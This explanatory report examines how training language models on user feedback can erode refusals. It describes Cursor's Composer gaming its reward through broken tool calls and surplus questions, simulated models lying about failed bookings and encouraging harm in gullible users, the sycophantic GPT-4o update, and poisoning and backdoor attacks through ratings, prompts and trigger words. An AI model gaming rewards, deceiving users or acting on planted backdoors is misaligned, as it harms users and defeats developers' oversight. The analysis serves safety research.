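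Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how close the model stays to that copy. The formula has the same form as the reward model's loss, but it replaces each answer's score with how much more likely the model has become to give that answer. Training on the user's verdict therefore directly changes the probabilities of the two answers the user saw.

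If a user picks compliance over refusal in the two-answer example, the first push on the log-odds is $\beta/2$ for any value of $p$. It doesn't matter how rarely the model would have complied, only that a compliant answer got into the pair. (The pushes from different methods are not comparable in size, since each method has its own settings, but the way they depend on $p$ is.)

Users more often rate one answer at a time. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, works with single thumbs:

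$$L_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big],$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-up,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{for a thumbs-down.}\end{cases}$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. To calculate it, divide the answer's current probability by its probability under the frozen copy, then take the logarithm. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen copy, and training treats this estimate as a constant. The company chooses $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, the weights on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies. $D$ is the set of rated answers, and $v$ is the value of an answer, which training is designed to increase.

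In the invented case, KTO would make the malware answer more likely after that prompt. A thumbs-down on a refusal makes that refusal less likely but doesn't determine what replaces it. With only two possible answers, the replacement has to be compliance, but a real model could also move towards a more polite refusal or one that offers something useful and harmless.

### Treating the next message as feedback

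Most people never click a rating button, but many write back. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn the user's next message, $o$, into a training signal. They put it into the prompt, labelled as a future message from the user, and ask the same model how probable each token of its original answer would have been if it had known what was coming. The signal for token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{p_i^{\text{hindsight}}}{p_i^{\text{original}}},$$

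where $p_i^{\text{original}}$ is the probability that the model gives the token without seeing the user's next message, and $p_i^{\text{hindsight}}$ is the probability that it gives the same token after seeing it.

Each token gets a positive number if it looks better with hindsight and a negative number if it looks worse. These numbers replace the reward in the policy gradient. In the researchers' example, a user asks for YES or NO and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains, and the unwanted words after YES get negative numbers. On average, the update pulls the model towards the answers it would have given after seeing the complaint.

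The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which yielded about 50,000 follow-up messages. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, with small gains on the other benchmarks. When trained instead on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, the model still improved slightly on AlpacaEval and instruction following, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. When the next message changed the subject, the training signal was close to zero. The gains were modest, but the training used old logs of other models' answers and no ratings.

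The method can make a model easier to misuse. Suppose the model refuses a request for malware, and the user replies that they are testing their own company's security. If that excuse would have worked, the model assigns the refusal a lower probability once it has seen the reply. Training then makes the model less likely to refuse the original request, which contained no excuse. Behaviour that took a jailbreak in the log becomes slightly closer to the default, without anyone rating the responses.

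A follow-up can also have the opposite effect. If someone gets an answer about a sedative and then says they plan to slip it into another person's drink, the helpful answer should look worse in hindsight, and the model would learn some caution. The effect depends on how the model interprets the follow-up, so a persuasive lie does more damage than an honest admission.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell well-meant from adversarial feedback. They suggest the hindsight prompt could include principles for interpreting what users say. Their main benchmarks measure instruction following, writing, reasoning and knowledge, so they don't show how the method affects refusals.

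In a separate experiment, they trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on replies from a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. The model adapted very quickly, but all the feedback came from one user with fixed tastes. In a provider's pool of logs, that user's replies would compete with those of millions of others.

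A company can use the same technique without giving users this influence. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a version in which a hint constructed for training replaces the user's message. If the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools, and training moves the model towards what it would have done with that list.

### Cursor's live training loop

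Cursor has also trained models on what users do with their output, updating them several times a day. This is online reinforcement learning from implicit feedback, in which the deployed model produces the answers and users' behaviour supplies the reward.

The company began with Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the idea with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $q$, a suggestion earns $0.75q - 0.25(1-q) = q - 0.25$ on average, so the model does best to make one only when $q$ is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and a few other things. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting the data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours. The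 resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor then extended the method to Composer, which edits files and runs commands on a user's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
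2. Its systems collect billions of tokens from these sessions and convert the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users and starts again.

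The policy gradient assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers, but after an update the old sessions come from a slightly different model. Quick releases keep this mismatch small. Even so, the signal is noisy and each update needs a great deal of data.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. These improvements are small, but they show that implicit feedback can shift a commercial model toward what its users reward. Cursor says part of the reward comes from the model's edits but doesn't publish the rest, so it is unclear whether the reward uses the same measures as the test. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Cursor's Federico Cassano said only that the company looks for signs that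 a user was "happy or sad" with the model's output.

Cassano also explained that Cursor can't build a model entirely this way, because nobody would use a bad model and there would be no feedback to learn from. Cursor first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulated coding sessions, then uses live feedback mostly to adjust the already capable model. Composer can try the same task many times in simulation, but a real user gives it one attempt, and a strange answer loses that user's goodwill.

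Malicious users usually have little reason to rate answers, but that offers no protection here, because someone who asks for a password stealer and keeps the code has behaved just like a satisfied programmer. There is also much less time to notice the misuse. In the invented case, months pass between the conversation and the next training run, but in Cursor's loop the session could affect the model that same day, before an investigation into the account had properly begun. Tests before release could be a safeguard, but the ones the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes cover coding ability, instruction following and behaviour such as over-eager editing, not misuse.

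SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Cursor described the loop before the sale, so SpaceX may have changed it since.

### What Composer learned by accident

Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to exploit flaws in the reward, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training creates more of these flaws but also makes them easier to discover, because real users complain when a model cheats them. This argument is reasonable for ordinary coding but fails for misuse, because a user who got forbidden help has no reason to complain.

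Cursor's model Composer learned to exploit two flaws in its training setup. One was that Cursor discarded any example containing an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Under the policy gradient, negative rewards made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely. Since probabilities have to add up to one, broken calls became more likely even though they were never rewarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

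A provider that screens misuse out of live training could make the same mistake. Suppose it discards every conversation in which the model gave forbidden help but keeps the refusals, and each refusal gets a reward of −1 because users reply with annoyance. In the two-answer example, the model refuses with probability $1-p$, and each refusal now raises the log-odds of complying by $p$. The expected push is $p(1-p)$, the same as if the provider had rewarded compliance. If the provider instead keeps the forbidden answers and also gives them −1, the two expected pushes cancel, and a heavier penalty on those answers teaches the model to refuse. Subtracting the average reward of the remaining examples for that prompt would also remove the effect here, but this is hard when each real prompt has only one answer.

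The other flaw was that Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Part of the reward came from its edits, so it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. Its rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. A refusal doesn't contain any edits either, so a reward with this flaw could have made Composer more reluctant to help with anything difficult, including malware.

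## When a successful misuse episode is scored as a success

Suppose the malware conversation from the invented case reaches the training pool. Its effect on the next model depends on how the company scores the answer. The user got a working program and clicked the thumbs-up. If the model had refused, the same user might have clicked the thumbs-down, sent an annoyed reply or left. User satisfaction usually indicates a good answer, but when the request is forbidden, an answer that serves the user better is worse by the provider's rules, so the user rates it higher when it should be rated lower.

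A company that knew which requests were forbidden could reverse users' ratings of the responses to them. It can't do this for every complaint about a refusal, because many refusals are mistakes. When a model refuses a nurse's question about overdoses, the nurse's thumbs-down is feedback the company needs, but it looks the same as a thumbs-down from someone who wanted to poison a relative.

### How users react to refusals

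The best evidence on ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, using a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers to find the refusals. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, so people seem to mind being refused on ethical grounds more than being told the model can't do something.

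The penalty for refusing was smaller when the prompt clearly concerned something like illegal activity. That is mildly reassuring about blatant requests, but many people visit the Arena to test models, and they can approve of a refusal in a way that someone who needs malware can't. The figures also combine justified refusals with needless ones.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated the motive from the request by giving 480 people neutral-sounding queries along with a motive to imagine. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or as someone looking for material to turn against a particular group. Participants preferred full compliance whichever motive they imagined. Those with a malicious motive reacted even more negatively to a refusal than those with a benign one, although refusing them was correct.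 This is only indirect evidence about people who want malware, because the participants were role-playing and the researchers made sure that none of the answers contained anything harmful.

Companies can make refusals less unpopular. In the same experiment, giving general information without usable detail produced less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that adding an explanation raised satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. People who saw no refusals rated their answers 3.38 on average. A company that trains on user ratings would therefore still train against refusals, though less strongly.

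Feedback inferred from users' behaviour is harder to interpret. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used this randomness to compare what users in the LMSYS and WildChat collections did after a refusal with what they did after an answer. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group that he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no distinguishable effect.

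Raw continuation rates can make refusals look much worse than they are. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. A company that treated every early departure as a complaint would therefore overstate how much its users dislike refusals, and could train the same error into its reward model.

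In one group of risky GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, users often kept talking because the model had refused them. After a refusal, 41% of their messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produce the content it had just withheld. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeated or escalated the request. A reward for keeping people talking could therefore favour refusals in this group for reasons unrelated to safety, while a reward that counts repeated requests as dissatisfaction would penalise them.

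### Adding a safety score

Companies rarely train on user approval alone. Suppose a company combines a user score $U$, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, with a safety score $S$, which is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for a forbidden one. It gives them weights $w_U$ and $w_S$, so the reward for answer $y$ is

$$R(y) = w_U\,U(y) + w_S\,S(y).$$

Say that complying with the malware request has a 90% chance of a thumbs-up and refusing has a 10% chance. The refusal is safe and scores 1. The safety grader is less sure about the malware answer and gives it $1-q$, where $q$ is the grader's estimate of the probability that the answer breaks the rules. The advantage of complying is then

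$$R(\text{comply}) - R(\text{refuse}) = 0.8\,w_U - q\,w_S.$$

If this number is positive, training makes the model more likely to comply, and if it is negative, more likely to refuse. (In the two-answer example from the previous section, the expected push on the log-odds is this number times $p(1-p)$.)

We can take realistic weights from Meta's training on heart reactions. Han and colleagues weighted their safety reward model at 0.3 and P[Love], which predicts hearts, at 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. Since each reward model had its own prompts, the sums below only illustrate the trade-off.

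| Grader's estimate that the answer is forbidden ($q$) | Advantage of complying, user weight 0.1 | Advantage of complying, user weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| 50% | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| 10% | +0.05 | +0.21 |

Complying wins only if the grader assigns a violation a probability below about 27% with the lower user weight, or below 80% with the higher one. User approval can therefore prevail because the company gave it too much weight or because the grader missed the problem. If the grader assigns a violation a probability of 100%, complying wins in this example only when the user weight exceeds 0.375.

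Meta's mixture also included a helpfulness score with a weight of 0.7. A helpfulness grader will tend to score a working program higher than a refusal when the request seems plausible. If the difference is 0.5, it adds 0.35 to the advantage of complying, while the user score adds only 0.08 at the lower weight. The company's own grader would then reward the malware answer even if the user had never rated it. The user's approval matters most when the other scores nearly cancel out.

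With these numbers, helpfulness would outweigh safety even if the safety grader were certain, since 0.35 is more than 0.3. A company can prevent this by giving any answer judged forbidden the lowest possible reward, however highly users and helpfulness graders rate it. This doesn't help when the safety grader judges a forbidden answer acceptable.

Han and colleagues found that answers users marked with a heart tended to be more helpful but less safe. Their model's average safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights they gave this signal, although one weight was three times the other. Lowering the weight may therefore not reduce the loss of safety proportionally. But the average covers many kinds of answer, so the fall doesn't show that the model gave more help with serious misuse.

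### Would the disguise fool the grader too?

The grader reads the same false story that the user told the model. If the grader and the model come from the same company, they may also have learned from similar examples and overlook similar problems.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much a stated motive affects graders by having five open reward models and GPT-4o score responses to the same request, ranging from flat refusal to full compliance. When an innocent-looking request came with a malicious motive, most of the graders switched from preferring compliance to preferring refusal. That is the right response when a user honestly states bad intent, but it also means that a malicious user who supplies a benign motive can get the score intended for an honest user.

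The results for requests that looked harmful were less consistent. Two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whether the motive was benign or malicious. A company that used one of these models as its only grader would reward the malware answer even if the user had admitted a malicious motive.

AI graders penalize refusals less than users do. In a companion paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the Arena comparisons. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, against 8% with users. After adjusting for length and other features, refusing on ethical grounds lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. The AI judges' task was simply to choose the better answer. Replacing users with a general-purpose AI judge would weaken the pressure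 against refusals without removing it, so a company still needs a grader with specific safety instructions.

A safety grader has some advantages over the model that answered. It can read the finished answer, and a program that collects saved passwords and sends them to a stranger is recognisable as malicious whatever the user said about it. Reading the answer helps less with a network scanner, because security teams and attackers can use the same program. The grader may also be a newer model than the one in the log, and it can spend more time on the question because nobody is waiting for a reply.

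The grader can also read the rest of the session. The user may name a victim or ask how to get a program past antivirus software on someone else's computer. If the user split the task into innocent-looking steps, the grader can see them together. It can also see failed attempts, and if the user has already given three different cover stories for one request, it has good reason to distrust the fourth. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations that Kireyev examined, jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of the non-empty messages after a refusal, compared with 4.6% after the model complied.

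P[Love], the user approval model in Meta's experiment, scored an answer from the latest prompt and up to ten earlier turns, without seeing what the user wrote afterwards. Even a company that reviews whole sessions can use the later messages only to judge the logged answer. If it has a new model answer the same prompt, the new answer has no later messages to judge it by. To use what it learned from the old session, the company would have to store its verdict on that session with the prompt and give it to the grader.

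Judging an episode by what happened later also fails when nothing incriminating follows. In the invented case, the user's first disguised request worked, the program ran, and the user left. People can also start a new chat for each step so that no single session reveals the plan.

### Two labelling choices from 2022

Companies faced a simpler version of this problem when paid workers supplied most of the feedback. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, it told labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness as they ranked answers for training. It put truthfulness and harmlessness first when it evaluated the finished model. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more toxic when asked outright for toxic text. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the labellers' priorities, because a model trained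 to follow instructions will follow bad ones too. It does show that even careful, paid labellers can produce the wrong signal for misuse if their instructions favour the person asking.

Anthropic took the opposite approach in the same year with workers it paid to attack its chatbot. At each turn, a worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one, which kept the attack going. These choices resembled those of a malicious user, but Anthropic reversed them when it trained a reward model, treating the less harmful answer as the preferred one. Successful attacks therefore served as examples of what to avoid.

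Anthropic could do this because it had set up the attacks and knew what every click meant. The log of a real misuse episode does not include that information. If a detector flags the conversation, the company can treat it the same way, but an unflagged episode keeps the positive or negative score the user gave it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the clearest case of user feedback helping push a widely used model in a direction its developer didn't want. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

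The update combined the new signal from users' ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is the outweighing problem from the numerical example, although OpenAI hasn't published the weights. Its explanation was also an early assessment that didn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

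The update is evidence of sycophancy, not misuse. OpenAI didn't report that the new model gave more help with malware or weapons. It released the model after running safety tests that could have blocked the launch, and these were mostly about harm by malicious users. It had no launch test for sycophancy. The ratings may have changed the model's personality without much affecting its refusals, or its refusals may have weakened in ways the tests didn't cover.

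OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That makes sense for flattery, which people may come to regret, but it would do little about misuse, because a fraudster whose phishing emails work has reason to stay satisfied.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, looking for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by agreeing that neighbours were conspiring against them. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement on Claude's advice, and those users often expressed regret. Misuse usually harms someone other than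 the user, and that person doesn't get to rate the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a company's reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, would correct the bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select among the answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores didn't change the rate of troubling answers much, so the reward model neither reinforced nor counteracted the users' apparent preference. A safety grader trained specifically on malware and weapons should do better on those subjects, because its training would include examples of what to penalise.

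### Learning to treat 2% of users differently

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows in simulation how much training can change a model when user approval is the only reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models, which also rated its answers. They then trained it on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels using KTO, the method for single ratings described earlier, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

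The experiments used four settings. In one, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, violence or theft. In another, they asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed with an error they didn't see. The other two involved advice about a risky decision and questions about politics. The simulated users tended to approve of answers that encouraged them, agreed with them or concealed the booking failure.

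The model learned to seek that approval within a few rounds of training. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In the therapy setting, it encouraged drug use and violence, and sometimes gave advice on how to engage in them. This is close to misuse, since the model came to help with things its safety training had taught it to discourage. The harmful behaviour consistently spread to other topics within the same setting, and often to other settings. This bears on the third condition, whether the learned behaviour carries over to other prompts.

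Not every user would reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. One group approved of harmful encouragement and had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other group gave more sensible ratings and had descriptions suggesting independence.

Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the others appropriate advice. Two users who differed only in how their character was described could get opposite advice. The model could also learn to target gullible users through other consistent differences between the groups, without being told who was gullible.

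An average score hides behaviour that a model learns to show only to certain users. If 98 users in 100 punish a behaviour and two reward it, a model that treats everyone alike gets the most reward by avoiding it, but a model that can tell the groups apart gets more by showing it only to the two. Disguised misuse could be reinforced in the same way. If a style of cover story regularly gets past the safety grader, training can teach the model to comply with requests that use it while still refusing the same requests stated plainly.

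Standard published tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. The model trained with such users as 2% of its users scored about the same as the original. A provider that tested its new model only with plain malware requests might similarly see no change in refusals.

The researchers tried two kinds of remedy:

- **More safety training.** They mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, in amounts up to 75% of the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, making the model look safer than it was.
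- **A second model as a filter.** They had GPT-4o-mini look for harmful conversations, trying a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They removed the conversations it identified or, in one variant, used them as negative examples. This often helped, but no version worked best everywhere.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter often failed to flag this as harmful.

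In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the worst material, but the model still became harmful after training on borderline conversations that the filter had passed. It seems to have extrapolated from them. If slightly more indulgent answers keep earning more approval, a model may go on to give much more indulgent ones. This suggests that a provider could remove every conversation containing working malware and still teach the model some willingness to help with misuse through the borderline conversations that remain.

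There are good reasons not to apply the 2% figure directly to a chatbot company. Approval was the only reward in the basic experiment, whereas a company would normally combine it with its own graders. The 2% was also a share of therapy conversations in which the user was already tempted to do something harmful. The share among all conversations on a general chatbot would be far smaller, although the total number could still be large. The simulated users also rated more consistently than real people do. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small by current standards.

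### Does the malicious user's rating matter?

Malicious users have little reason to rate answers, so successful misuse may rarely receive a thumbs-up. If so, the wrong sign of the reward would matter only in theory.

This objection works well against the idea that one malicious user's positive rating teaches the next model to write malware. It is weaker when training uses a reward model, because the bias against refusals can come from other users. Curious people, impatient people and people with legitimate requests all dislike being refused. A reward model trained on their reactions can learn to give refusals low scores, as P[Love] did, and apply this to a malware request that nobody rated, so the malicious user may contribute only the prompt.

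Implicit feedback doesn't require a click, as Cursor showed by training on edits that users kept. Companies also have a commercial reason to value user approval, since it correlates with retention. In Meta's data, new users whose first-day share of thumbs-ups was 10 points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For hearts, the odds were 8% higher. These correlations help explain why a company would want to train on user approval even after seeing its side effects.

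The better objection is that company graders usually outweigh user feedback. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness and safety together had at least three times the weight of users' heart reactions. OpenAI withdrew its update after user feedback and other changes weakened its main reward signal. For plain requests to build malware or weapons, a competent safety grader with enough weight should easily outweigh the user's approval, and training on the log would then make the model more likely to refuse.

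However, a grader's average accuracy overstates how well it will do on successful misuse. In successful episodes, a disguise already worked on the deployed model, and the unflagged ones also got past the provider's monitoring. Suppose a grader catches 99% of all forbidden requests, but only half of those that got past both the model and the monitoring. Company graders would then determine the reward in almost every case, but half of the unflagged successes would still count in favour of complying.

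## What users can do by poisoning the feedback on purpose

A poisoner chooses prompts and ratings to change the next model. If poisoners can't change it much with ordinary accounts, a similar number of people who misuse a chatbot for its output should change it even less.

In 2016, trolls' messages led Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive tweets, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), so Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours online. Most chatbots now learn from users more slowly, because companies collect the data first and train on it later.

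### An attack with only prompts and ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only type prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. The model writes every answer, so the attacker can't submit a false statement as training data without first getting the model to write it.

In the researchers' method, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a normal answer and the one the attacker wants, then gives the wanted answer a thumbs-up and the normal one a thumbs-down. The randomness matters because a model already certain to give an answer learns almost nothing from a thumbs-up for it.

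The researchers mostly used KTO, the method for single ratings. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down have equal weight, the expected push at the start of training is proportional to $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the wanted answer. The push is largest when $p$ is 50%, as in the earlier two-answer example, so the attacker's best prompt is one that gets the wanted answer half the time.

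Models complied with the coin-toss request. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of attempts, and the small open model Qwen 2.5-7B did so in 47%. Zephyr-7B, the open model in the main experiments, included the false answer in 68% of its responses, sometimes with extra text.

Hillel and colleagues then simulated the logs and trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public feedback dataset. Some poisoned examples described an invented animal called a wag. In two-option questions about such inventions, the model chose a false claim over a correct denial 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the plain question "What is a wag?" to each poisoned prompt. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

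Random guessing between two options gives 50%, so at 51% the model had stopped rejecting the false claim but did not prefer it, and at 65% it had only a mild preference for it.

False financial headlines had a stronger effect. The model chose them 34% of the time before training and 80.7% after. About 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant change. When the researchers mixed in 100 times as many ordinary examples as poisoned ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time.

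The attack also taught the model to write code that fetches data from a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the site's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. This flaw appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote in open-ended tests. This is probably the most worrying result, because these tests resemble normal use of a coding assistant.

### Where the attack was weak

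The model seldom repeated invented facts or false news when it had to write its own answer. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it kept answering from what it had learned before. False content appeared, in 16% of answers, only when the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and no user of a large chatbot could supply half of its feedback.

The odd prompt seems to be the main limit on how well users can plant a false claim. In a separate test, the researchers used direct access to the training data to pair plain questions with false answers. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of two-option questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers, again with only 200 poisoned examples. An ordinary user can get the false answer only through a contrived request, and most of what the model learns from it doesn't carry over to other prompts.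 The habit of writing insecure code carried over better, perhaps because the model could already write such code and training only had to make it more likely.

The effects were also small with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. The paper reports 11% for the two-option questions and 5% for open-ended answers. It describes these results as comparable to KTO's, but they look much weaker.

None of these experiments tried to make a model refuse less. A poisoner with that aim would need a jailbreak that works about half the time. A disguised request usually contains the real one, much as the more successful wag prompt contained the plain question, so training on the disguised request might also make the model more likely to comply with the plain one. But unlike a claim about wags, working malware might set off a safety grader.

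### Poisoning without ratings

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who supplies only prompts and cannot rate the answers. The company's reward model scores the model's replies. The researchers looked for prompts that produced toxic answers with high reward scores and added a politician's name to each prompt. Reinforcement learning then linked the name with toxic answers. The attack relies on the reward model's mistakes, just as a disguised malware request relies on a safety grader wrongly accepting it.

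They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on data in which 1% of the prompts were poisoned. Its toxicity score was 0.254 when a prompt mentioned the politician and 0.078 when it didn't. The original model scored below 0.08 either way. Poisoning more of the prompts didn't make the model more toxic. The score for prompts that mentioned the politician was 0.179 when 5% of the training prompts were poisoned and 0.217 when half were, so the result at 1% may be partly due to chance.

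Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten users could supply 1% of the prompts, based on InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, and on training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. In a set of ten million, 1% would be 100,000 prompts. Their reward models were small public classifiers for toxicity or sentiment, which are probably much easier to fool than a large company's graders.

### A secret word that switches off refusals

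*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests an attack on refusals. The attacker is a dishonest paid rater who writes harmful requests ending in a secret word, sees two answers to each and marks the more harmful one as better. A chatbot user has similar power only when the company lets them choose between two answers.

The researchers simulated this with a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. Poisoning 0.5% of it, or 212 conversations, reduced the smaller reward model's accuracy in picking the safer answer from 73% to 43% when the secret word was present.

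The chatbot trained on the reward model's scores was much harder to corrupt. The secret word unlocked harmful answers only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, but it then worked even on subjects the poisoned examples hadn't covered. About 3% was enough if the attacker concentrated on one subject, such as murder, though the effect then hardly spread to other subjects. Poisoning 3% also worked when the reinforcement learning ran through the data twice, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5%.

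Reinforcement learning probably gives this protection because the attacker no longer chooses the answers. A model that nearly always refuses will seldom write a harmful answer for the corrupted reward model to score highly, so training pushes it only slightly toward such answers, as it did when success was rare in the two-answer example.

Later training can also suppress an earlier backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning. The model then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Subsequent preference training on clean data, with either DPO or a reward model, cut that rate to nearly zero.

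However, the backdoor was dormant. When Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data, compliance returned in every model they trained with DPO and in all but the smallest of those they trained with a reward model. With a reward model, poisoning 5% of the preferences did almost nothing alone but worked in combination with the earlier poison. A provider that uses the same users' logs for both stages could let one attacker poison both. With DPO, poisoning 2% of the preference pairs produced full compliance in their smallest model without any earlier poison. The attacker here could reverse preferences between existing answers, which is more control than Hillel and colleagues allowed.

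### A share of the data or a number of examples?

A large provider's size protects it from almost anyone if poisoning requires 5% of all feedback, but gives it no protection if a few hundred examples are enough.

The best evidence for a fixed number of poisoned documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents didn't work, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

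The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to training on chat logs. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But in all of these experiments the attacker wrote the whole training example, including the answer, which a chatbot user can't do.

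Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure seems to contradict this, but they never varied the size of the dataset. In their data, 5% was about 2,100 comparisons, so either the share or the number of poisoned comparisons could explain the result. They argue that the share matters more, because two passes over data with 3% poison had less effect than one pass over data with 5%. This is weak evidence, because repeating old examples isn't the same as adding new ones.

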